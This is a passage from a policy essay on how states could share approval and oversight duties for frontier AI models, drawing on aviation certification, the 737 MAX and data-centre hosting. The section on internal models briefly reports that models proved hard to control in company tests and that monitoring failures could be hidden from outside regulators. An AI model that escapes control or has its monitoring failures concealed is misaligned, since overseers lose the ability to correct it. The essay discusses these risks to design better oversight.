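The developer's state may be the best informed, but it also has the most to gain from approving the model. Regulators of a small, specialised industry often depend on it for expertise and may come to share its outlook, a problem known as regulatory capture. This risk is particularly high in AI because only a few companies build the most capable models, and they can pay experts far more than a government can. Their home state may also want the tax revenue, or want to use the models in its armed forces.

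Rivalry between states adds to the pressure, because a government that believes it is racing another country will be reluctant to hold back its own company for six months, particularly if the danger is uncertain. Trager and colleagues noted that the major powers' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation, where they all want safe aircraft and none loses much by agreeing on how to check that aircraft are safe.

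Governments sometimes use approvals to gain leverage in disputes, even in aviation. On 29 January 2026 President Trump said that Canada had "wrongfully, illegally" refused to certify some American-made Gulfstream jets, and threatened to decertify aircraft made in Canada, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). He also threatened a 50% tariff. Canada's industry minister replied that certification was already well under way and that Canada did not politicise it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Says Jet Approval Trump Complained About Is Underway* (2026). Canada's regulator certified the two remaining models less than four weeks later. It may well have reached the same decision without the threats, but outsiders have no good way to tell. A smaller country that wanted to examine an American AI model for itself could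 face similar pressure and be less able to resist it.

Finally, people abroad have no say in the approval. Kenyan bank customers cannot vote in American elections, and an American regulator answers to a government whose voters would benefit from the company's success. Trager and colleagues proposed giving seats on the international organisation's board to states with and without frontier AI companies. This would give countries like Kenya some influence over the standards, but not over the decision to release a particular model.

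### How the United States approved the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test of these arguments because the State of Design had one of the world's most experienced regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied for approval in June 2012 and received it in March 2017.

The new version had larger engines and a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing needed MCAS to make the aircraft handle as the regulations required in certain manoeuvres. But MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29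 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The FAA then asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review how the agency had certified the flight control system. The team had an independent chairman and 28 other members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional authorities, including those of China and the European Union. Its findings are in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

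US law allows the FAA to let a manufacturer's employees make certification decisions on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. Two technical staff were assigned to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and handed over more as the project went on. It at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those too.

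The review team concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. It did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise. Boeing had originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. Some certification documents were never updated to match, and the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design. Information about MCAS had also disappeared from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board responsible for training requirements was not fully aware of the function.

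The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This can't be proved, but it is the judgement of specialists who spent two weeks reviewing Boeing's certification records. They also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, and internal procedures that discouraged those employees from contacting FAA engineers directly. However, the team had only about five months, and its recommendations came from individual members rather than from a consensus.

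Another problem was that Boeing could certify the MAX as a modification of an older aircraft. Some parts had to meet current rules, while others only had to meet rules dating back as far as 1967. The process handled individual changes well enough, but not their combined effects. AI companies, too, often build a new model by modifying an earlier one. A regulator that examined only the changes the company listed could likewise miss their combined effects. For example, a modest increase in ability may matter much more once the model also has access to email, a bank account or other software.

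The team also warned that meeting every regulation does not ensure safety when a system is complex enough to behave in ways no rule covers. Annex 8's requirement to withhold approval from an aircraft with a known or suspected danger is meant to address this, but it did not help here because the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to suspect a danger. An AI testing centre could miss dangers for the same reason if it relied on the developer to choose the tests, run them and point out what was new.

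### What other authorities accepted

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the American approval rather than just recognising it, but under an agreement that discouraged repeating American work. Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021) quotes the 2011 agreement, under which each agency would rely on the other's tests and decisions "to the maximum extent practicable". EASA's director said in AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) that the agency's involvement in American projects gradually shrank after the agreement.

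The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX model and EASA validated it in the same month. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency concentrated on new features that others had pointed out to it, difficult questions of compliance, and differences between American and European rules. It looked closely at the engines, the new spoilers and the cockpit displays, but not at MCAS, because, it said, nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS as new or critical.

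Besides having limited information, a second authority can miss a fault even in an area it has chosen to examine. EASA had examined unreliable airspeed readings and the rules on electrical wiring before the crashes. When it returned to these subjects afterward, it found that the procedure for unreliable airspeed overloaded the pilots and that some of the wiring did not comply with the rules.

After the MAX's approval, the US and the EU began to rely even more on each other. Aviation Today (2017) reported in October that the latest revision of the US-EU procedures would allow "increased acceptance of approvals" without any technical involvement by the validating authority. This saved time and money, and there was no obvious sign yet that it was dangerous.

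### Grounding the aircraft and checking it again

EASA's report gives the main dates, apart from the American decision to let the aircraft return, which AVweb reported.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA orders changes to the flight manual; EASA adopts the order the same day |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines crash |
| 11 March 2019 | China tells its airlines to stop flying the MAX; the FAA informs other countries that it is reviewing planned changes to MCAS |
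| 12 March 2019 | EASA suspends all MAX flights in Europe, including those of foreign airlines |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada and the United States ground the MAX |
| November 2020 | The FAA allows it to return to service |
| 27 January 2021 | EASA allows it to return to service |

The State of Design thus acted two days after China and one day after Europe. That delay did not cause another crash, and the FAA had some reason to wait for evidence. The response to the first crash was a more serious problem. The November order reached other countries quickly, as Annex 8 is meant to ensure, but it only gave pilots instructions for responding if the nose kept going down and did not change the software. Authorities that adopted the order also accepted its assumption that pilots would respond in time, and four months later the Ethiopian crew could not regain control.

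If the State of Design alone could have grounded the aircraft, China and Europe would have had to wait for the United States to act. An AI treaty that gave the developer's state the sole power to withdraw a model would create the same problem.

EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own investigation. One of its conditions for letting the MAX fly again was an independent review that went beyond Boeing's proposed fixes, as Wings reported. It ultimately required the same modifications to the aircraft as the FAA, according to AVweb. It also imposed some additional limits, including a ban on certain approaches that require very precise navigation, and got Boeing to commit to improving the sensor system further. The extra work therefore produced a few more safeguards and some independent confirmation that the American fixes were adequate.

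EASA's director told reporters that the agency had "stopped this trend" towards relying on American decisions. The two sides kept validation, however. The current rules, in the FAA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, date from June 2025. EASA (2025) lists subjects that need particular attention when the agency validates American airliners, and an item on system safety requirements was added in December 2025.

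The FAA has also kept more of the certification work for itself. When it certified the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other critical areas. It still delegates some work in production. In July the FAA (2026) allowed Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after the agency and Boeing had been issuing them in alternate weeks.

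The larger MAX 10 received American certification in October 2026 (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). Canada and Europe had not yet approved it, though Boeing hoped they would within "months" (Ostrower, *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in “months”*). A news report carried by Euronext attributed some of the delay to a problem with engine de-icing, so closer oversight was not the only cause. Officials from both agencies said their relations were much better. Fatal accidents are so rare that it is too early to say how much safer the new approach has made aircraft.

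### What the United States and China require of AI developers

AI has no equivalent of a type certificate that other states could rely on. US federal law does not appear to require government approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. The main federal measure is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and developers' participation is voluntary (PBS News, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026).

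The order directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the National Security Agency will run the tests. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners that the government helps to select. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

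The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models before the order. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of the agencies the order assigned tasks to, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to check models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks before release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It could become the technical core of an American approval system, but currently developers can decline to take part and CAISI cannot block a release.

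Foreign governments would also struggle to rely on a classified result. They could learn that the model had gone through the process, but not necessarily what the agencies asked it to do or how it performed. There are good reasons to keep some cyberattack tests secret, but Ireland would then have to trust the American conclusion without seeing the evidence, as EASA partly did with the MAX.

California and New York have passed binding rules for AI developers, but neither law requires the state to test a model or approve its release. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents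 to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

China exercises more control before release, but mainly over services for its own public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the authorities can keep a public chatbot off the Chinese market until they accept its filing. The tests providers must carry out focus heavily on prohibited content, including political content, so passing them provides fairly little evidence about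 whether a model could help someone attack a foreign power grid.

The *Interim Measures* also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company that serves a model only to customers in Brazil could therefore avoid these particular rules. This is almost the reverse of the State of Design's role, because the duty depends on where the users are, not on who built the model.

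None of these American or Chinese rules gives people abroad a right to have a model tested or corrected, or their governments a right to a warning. SB 53 comes closest in one respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people without requiring them to be in California. People abroad can also read the reports that companies publish. But foreign governments are not on the law's list of bodies to which California may pass incident reports.

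General international law might impose a weak duty on the developer's state. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government that knew a company was about to release a model capable of serious harm abroad might breach that duty by doing nothing. It is much less clear that the duty would require the government to look for such models, which is the task a treaty would most need to assign.

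### Models that stay inside the company

Companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the article, the companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

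The sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models, so it is hard to judge how dangerous they are. Other governments face the same difficulty. Kenya can at least test a model on the market as a customer would, but it may not know that a model exists if it runs only inside an American company. A host state might notice the computing power in use but would learn little from it about the model's abilities. The developer's state may be the only one that can find out what the model does and order the company to stop using it.

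A prototype airliner on a test flight mainly endangers its crew and people nearby, but an AI model used only inside the company that developed it could attack computers in another country if it had internet access. A thief who copied the model's weights could use them anywhere. The developer may also use the model to write code for its successors or to run the company's security, so a fault could affect later products before any regulator had examined the model.

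An approval duty that began only at release would not cover any of this. The American executive order has that weakness, since its period of government access comes before a release. China's *Interim Measures* do not cover purely internal use either. SB 53 does better because it requires the largest developers to include internal use in their risk frameworks and to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that use, normally every three months. But the companies still carry out the assessments, and the state sees only the summaries.

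Such a summary may leave out what an outsider most needs to know. Suppose a company reports strong monitoring of its internal models but withholds the examples in which the monitoring failed. A foreign government that read only the published report would think the monitoring was better than it is, and independent evaluators would discover the omission only if the company chose to show them the full version.

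The developer's state could require access to the full records and an inspection before a company begins using a powerful model widely for its own work. The state would need to define "widely", perhaps by the number of employees using the model and whether it can change important systems without a person's approval. A rule that applied to every experiment would require too many inspections to manage.

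### When other states could rely on the approval

Despite the Boeing 737 MAX, the case for giving the developer's state the main duty to approve the model remains strong, because no other government has comparable access to the company or power over it. But other states would need much more than a certificate. The conditions below are inferences from aviation and current AI laws, and no state with a leading AI developer appears to meet all of them.

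The approval would first have to be compulsory. The developer's state would need legal power to inspect the model, delay its release or internal use, and order corrections later. It would also have to owe the other parties to the treaty a duty to keep and use these powers. Otherwise it could weaken its law after an election, and the states that had stopped doing their own tests would have no grounds for complaint.

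Government staff, or testers the government chooses and pays, should carry out the most important tests. The company could still do routine work, as Boeing does. The state should tell its treaty partners which tests it has delegated and how many qualified people it has to check them. A foreign regulator would have good reason to ask questions about an approval if the ratio were something like 45 officials to 1,500 company staff, though this would not prove the approval was bad.

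Each approval should come with a file that other regulators could read in confidence. EASA's experience suggests that the file should identify new or changed functions even if the developer considers them minor, since EASA lacked that information. It should also record failed tests, the assumptions behind the safeguards and any disagreements among the testers. Trager and colleagues described how the International Atomic Energy Agency protects intelligence supplied by member states by limiting access to a few staff under confidentiality agreements, and a similar arrangement could work for these files. Approval should lapse when the company changes the model substantially or gives it access to important new tools.

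People abroad would need a way to influence the decision. The treaty could allow any party to submit concerns or test results before approval, and require the developer's state to answer in writing. For instance, Kenya might send evidence that the model gave dangerous financial advice in Swahili, which an American tester could easily miss. The concern would then be harder to ignore, though Kenya would not have a veto.

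Other states should also keep the right to check the model and to suspend it within their own territory. Article 9 of the Chicago Convention, which offers a possible wording, lets a state temporarily restrict flying over its territory for public safety, with immediate effect, as long as it does not discriminate by nationality. An equivalent rule for AI would let Ireland or Kenya act before the United States had decided, while making it harder to use safety as an excuse for excluding a competitor.

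Someone would have to audit the regulator as well. Trager and colleagues suggested judging national systems by what they achieve as well as by their laws, as the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering. Auditors could check a sample of model approvals to see whether officials had found problems that the company had missed. If a regulator had approved twenty models without finding any such problems, its partners should probably do more of their own tests.

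Even with all these conditions, the United States and China are unlikely to rely on each other's approvals soon. Trager and colleagues considered a smaller club of aligned countries, which could share more information and start sooner but would have less legitimacy elsewhere. Its members could still exchange warnings about dangerous faults with outsiders. A government that received a warning could often test for the fault itself, so it would not need to trust the sender's whole approval system.

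## Assigning duties to the state that hosts the computers

Even if the US government approved the model in the example, anything that had to be done inside the data centres abroad would depend on the host states, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Ireland. A treaty therefore has to settle what duties a host state has to the others.

### What a host government can see and do

The UAE can send inspectors to the site in Abu Dhabi. They can count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and find out which employees can reach the machines that hold the weights. The police can seize equipment. The government can order the operator to shut down and, if the operator refuses, have the electricity company cut the power. The government is also best placed to defend the site against sabotage or attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*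 warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

Electricity use is easy for a host to measure, but it reveals less than one might expect. Abu Dhabi's share of the training run was 0.9×10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. To finish in 100 days (8.64×10^6 seconds), the company would need roughly:

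0.9×10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 8.64×10^6) ≈ 26,000 chips

The chips would draw about 36 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and the rest of the server. The grid operator would notice that load if the chips had their own building. On a one-gigawatt campus, they would account for less than 4% of the load, and the operator could not tell from the meter whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

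The company that operates the computers knows more about how they are used than the state that hosts them. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), most such companies already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. With these they could probably distinguish a large training run from other work and estimate how much computation it used.

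But operators cannot currently confirm what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which protects a customer's work from the operator, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research. For now, an Emirati inspector with the operator's full records might learn that a customer had trained a very large model, but not whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

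### Territory, operators and chips

A government can also have power over a data centre because a company from its country operates the centre or supplies the chips. In the table, an American cloud company runs the Abu Dhabi data centre with Nvidia chips.

| Source of control | Who has it | What that government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | UAE | Inspect the site, seize equipment, order a shutdown | It sees little of the customer's work, and the customer can move elsewhere |
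| Nationality of the operator | United States | Order the company to hand over records or refuse a customer, at all its sites | It cannot enter the building, and local law may forbid the company to obey |
| Nationality of the chip supplier | United States | Block a sale or attach conditions to it | Its leverage is greatest before delivery |

The third source of control, the supplier's, can also belong to a state that doesn't make the chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but US export law covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

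The export rules also depend on who is buying. Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* describes guidance that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued on 31 May 2026. Under this guidance, companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are located. A Chinese company's data centre in Brazil would therefore need one, though a Brazilian company's might not.

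The operator matters most once the chips are installed. The US government can no longer block the sale then, but it can still give orders to an American company that runs them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can require American providers to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad. China also claims power over data that its companies hold in other countries. If the host state objects, the company faces incompatible orders from two governments.

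### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to estimate how often an operator's nationality gives a foreign government a legal claim over a data centre. They searched 193 countries and found 775 non-US projects in 123 of them. The projects included supercomputers, cloud services and ordinary data centres, and some were only planned.

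The researchers first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country. They then read the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and recorded 26 facts about each project. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the facility or provided the cloud service, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclosed their computing capacity, so they used investment as a proxy.

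| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic (other than American or Chinese) | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Close to 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five, but these included many of the most expensive. They ran 27% of the projects that reportedly involved AI, and these accounted for 56% of the investment in such projects. A country that builds data centres at home to escape foreign control may therefore own the land and the building but still depend on a company that has to obey the US government.

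The 48% is quite uncertain because of the unidentified operators in the last row of the table. The figure could be anywhere from 48%, if none of them is American, to 84%, if all of them are. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power, because construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. China publishes little about its facilities, so the Chinese figures are probably too low.

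Searching for "sovereign compute projects" could also have skewed the sample, because it probably turned up more government-backed schemes than ordinary commercial data centres. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects were announced. The main finding, that American companies run a much larger share of the investment than of the projects, seems sound, but the 48% figure is not reliable enough to write into a treaty.

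More recent figures put most computing power in the United States itself. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Synergy Research Group that the country has 54% of the world's capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) looked only at large AI systems and found about 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. Companies, rather than governments or universities, owned around 80% of the total. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so the gap between the two US shares is smaller than it looks.

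The United States is both the largest host state and the home of the most important companies operating data centres in other countries. Rules for host states would apply to it more than to any other state, while rules based on the operator's nationality would give it influence in dozens of other countries. Many governments would see a treaty based only on the operator's nationality as American regulation of their data centres.

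### What operators could check

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for companies that supply computing power: securing the models on their machines, keeping records of large-scale use, verifying facts about customers and their work, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Governments already use companies in similar ways. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board.

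In the example, the data centre operator in Abu Dhabi would first identify the American company and whoever controlled it. When the job passed a reporting threshold, set low enough to catch split runs, the operator would send the customer's name and the amount of computation to a regulator. If the customer lacked a required licence, the operator would refuse the job or stop it.

The United States began to build such a system under President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110. It directed the government to make American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers because they could just as easily produce a dangerous model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the system is again mostly a proposal in the United States.

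These checks are weakest when the operator and the customer are the same company or close partners. Google, for instance, trains its models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues argued that the rules should also cover a company's internal use, because a developer with no outside customer could otherwise avoid them. Even then, Google would be reporting on itself, so an inspection by the host state would be more useful there than at a site where the operator has no stake in the model.

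Checking customers also becomes harder once a model is in service. A training run usually involves one identifiable customer and lasts for weeks, while a service may receive huge numbers of small requests, many from other software. *Beyond Training* points out that methods for identifying customers would have to work very differently at that stage, and that examining individual requests would intrude much more on users' privacy.

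Operators could also lose business to countries with fewer checks. A developer that disliked reporting its training runs could rent computers elsewhere, and a foreign ministry might avoid an American cloud company that had to send customer records to the US government. Heim and colleagues therefore thought the scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it. This is the best argument for a treaty on host states' duties, because a state that acts alone may just move the computation to another country.

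### When the operator is foreign

Suppose an American company splits a computing job between sites in Abu Dhabi and Texas, with the larger part in Texas. If only the UAE enforced the checks, it would see only the part in Abu Dhabi, and it might hesitate to enforce them against a company whose investment it had worked hard to attract. If only the United States enforced them, it could see the company's records for every site but would have to rely on the company's word about what was in the Abu Dhabi building.

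The UAE should probably be responsible by default, because it can make the checks a condition of operating on its territory. It could rely on the American system if the United States had a binding law and shared the results. Under this default, a site would still be checked if the operator's home state repealed its rules. The division below is an inference from the two governments' powers, and no treaty contains it.

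| Duty | Host state | Operator's home state |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers | Makes it a condition of operating the site | Sets common rules for the company's sites everywhere |
| Reporting large training runs | Receives reports about its own sites | Receives reports from all sites and adds them up |
| Securing the weights | Inspects the building, staff access and equipment | Checks the company's software and remote access |
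| Cutting off a customer | Can stop the work in its territory | Can stop the company from moving the customer to another country |

Both governments would need the power to stop a job, and they would sometimes disagree about using it. A treaty could let an order to stop take effect immediately and give the other government a short deadline to object. That rule would favour caution, but a host could abuse it to damage a foreign competitor. The government giving the order should therefore have to state its reasons in writing.

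A host government that controls the operator has less reason to report a problem. *Beyond Training* rated twenty ways of monitoring or restricting a deployed model and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. In that case, the developer's state might insist on inspection rights before the developer sends the weights abroad.

### American chips in the Gulf

These arrangements have been tried mainly in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2025) compared four projects and found that each divided control differently. The table shows how the projects stood in October 2025.

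| Project | Who controls the building | Who runs the computers | Known security agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42, an Emirati AI company close to the government | Microsoft runs its cloud service | A contract between the companies, negotiated with input from both governments |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | American firms such as OpenAI and Oracle, which Chavez expected to run the AI systems | No project-specific agreement |
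| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud service | None |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company | Humain | None |

The Microsoft contract went furthest. It set up a joint compliance committee that was supposed to meet every quarter, and G42 agreed to screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities. Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, without relying on Emirati courts. But the companies have not published the text, and the contract seems to cover only computers that Microsoft runs, not other G42 projects, which may be in the same building.

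Stargate is much larger. In May 2025 the U.S. and UAE governments announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Chavez reported that a preliminary agreement could let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about four-fifths of them for American companies. He expected the export licences to forbid Chinese technology and personnel at the sites, and to require activity logs, audits and access for U.S. inspectors.

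Under terms like these, the UAE would give up some control over its territory in return for chips. The UAE and the operator could agree to let American inspectors in to get the next shipment. This is a clever solution to the host-state problem, as long as the United States keeps requiring the licences.

The first large approvals followed that model. In November 2025 the department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives no details of these requirements.

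Eight months later, the United States stopped requiring licences for many Emirati buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, allows advanced chips to go without a licence to the Emirati government, G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, and restrictions on dangerous uses and users, such as weapons programmes, remain.

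Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) pointed out in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that when the licences ended, so did the limits they contained on China's use of Emirati data centres over the internet. The US government also lost some of its ability to see what happened at the sites and to protect model weights there. Leber and colleagues could find no new security commitments from the UAE in return.

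BIS justified the change by the two countries' close military and commercial ties and by the UAE's own system for controlling sensitive exports. BIS also has an officer in the UAE who works with the authorities there to stop smuggling. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran. These may be good reasons to trust the UAE with physical goods, but such export controls do little about a customer in another country who rents the chips remotely without moving them.

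The United States may regain some control by another route. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and the rule requires them to apply for a new one if they have not become American companies by then. Leber and colleagues reported that Emirati officials had promised that American investors would own most of G42. Majority American ownership would give the US government authority over the operator, replacing the licence conditions it gave up. Until that happens, the UAE controls the territory, and US leverage over G42 comes mainly from the deadline.

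The licence conditions were the most detailed host-state safeguards the United States had in the UAE, but it quickly removed the need for them by amending its own regulations, without Emirati consent or public comment. Security duties written into a treaty would be harder to drop because the other parties could object.

### Foreign law inside the building

Saudi Arabia has considered giving up more of a host's usual authority. Its Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. The draft would let a foreign government keep a data centre in Saudi Arabia for its own use and under its own law, if the two states signed an agreement. A company could run a second kind of site under a similar arrangement. In a third kind, a provider in Saudi Arabia would hold customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, and that state's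 courts could issue orders about the data with help from the Saudi authorities.

Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the draft, so foreign companies there cannot yet rely on it. Its main purpose is to reassure foreign customers that the Saudi government will not demand their data, and AI safety is at most a secondary concern.

Small versions of the first arrangement already exist and are usually called data embassies. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian part of the facility without Estonia's consent. That restriction makes sense for a backup of the land register, because Estonia needs to know that nobody else can seize the backup, and it poses little danger to anyone in Luxembourg.

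If a data embassy trained frontier models, the host could still see how much electricity it used and could probably cut the supply, but it could not inspect the site. If American law governed such a site in Saudi Arabia, a single government would at least have authority over the developer, the operator and the computers. But American inspectors would need an explicit right to enter, and the United States would have to accept a duty to use it. Otherwise the site might go uninspected, because Saudi Arabia could say it had no authority there and the United States could treat the site as too far away.

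The simplest solution is to leave large AI training and services out of any such immunity. If the two states include them anyway, they should specify in their agreement who will inspect the site and how the host will learn of a danger. Such an agreement would come close to transferring the host's duties.

### Home governments that restrict hosting abroad

The developer's or operator's home state may also try to influence which countries become hosts. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American companies building data centres abroad would face a "tremendous tax". Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, reported that he gave no details of how he would enforce it and had not yet told his officials. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reported that Trump also said his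 administration would block a proposed data centre in Finland.

The threatened tax is not yet law, and a new tax would normally need an act of Congress. It also seems inconsistent with the July rule, which made it easier for American companies to equip data centres in the UAE. The threat could still affect investment. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes it as an added risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

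Trump argued that China would otherwise take all the data centres. A tax might have the opposite effect to what he wants, at least for oversight. Gulf governments would probably still build data centres, but Emirati, Saudi or Chinese companies would operate more of them. The United States would then lose the authority it gets from having its own companies run the computers.

China is also considering restrictions, though on models and other AI technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover a Chinese company that deploys a restricted model on computers overseas, but not foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology that is already public. Until the controls are final, exporters of the listed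 technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

Under this draft, a Chinese company would need permission to put a restricted model in a data centre in São Paulo, but not to serve the same Brazilian customers from Shanghai. The risk to those customers is much the same either way, but if the model is hosted in Brazil, somebody there might copy the weights, and China would find it harder to get them back.

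A rule like this could still help a host state. The exporting government would know which foreign data centres held the model and could require the company to protect it. A treaty could oblige that government to tell the host what was arriving and what security it needed. Such an arrangement is plausible, since the Chinese commerce ministry has said that preventing misuse is one of its aims, but the ministry would probably be reluctant to give foreign officials a list of Chinese companies' most sensitive sites.

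### Remote pilot stations

A data centre that hosts AI is similar to the ground control station of a remotely piloted aircraft. The station could be in a different country from both the aircraft and the operator's main office, just as a data centre in Ireland can answer requests from Kenya, where its work takes effect. Airliners offer little guidance on hosts because their pilots travel with the aircraft.

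The new Annex 8 standards for remotely piloted aircraft treat the remote pilot station as a product to certify. Bentley (2026) explains in *Sofema Aviation Services Considers Key Expectations Related to Production Approval* that the State of Manufacture must now check stations as it does aircraft. That duty stays with the manufacturer's state even when an operator installs the station in another country.

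Applied to AI, this would give the host state a fairly modest role. The developer's state would approve the model and set the security standard for any computers that held it, and Ireland would check that the data centre met the standard. Ireland would not need to judge the model, a task it is badly placed to do.

Operators of pilotless aircraft must also tell the states they fly over where the aircraft are controlled from. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention forbids pilotless flights over another country without its special authorisation. Under Annex 2, ICAO's rules of the air, an operator requesting that authorisation must give the number and location of its remote pilot stations, and explain how one station will hand over control to another and what will happen if the link to the aircraft fails. Kenya has no comparable right to know that an American model used by Kenyans is running in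 Ireland, or that the company has moved it to Finland. A treaty could easily create one, since the company already knows where its model is running.

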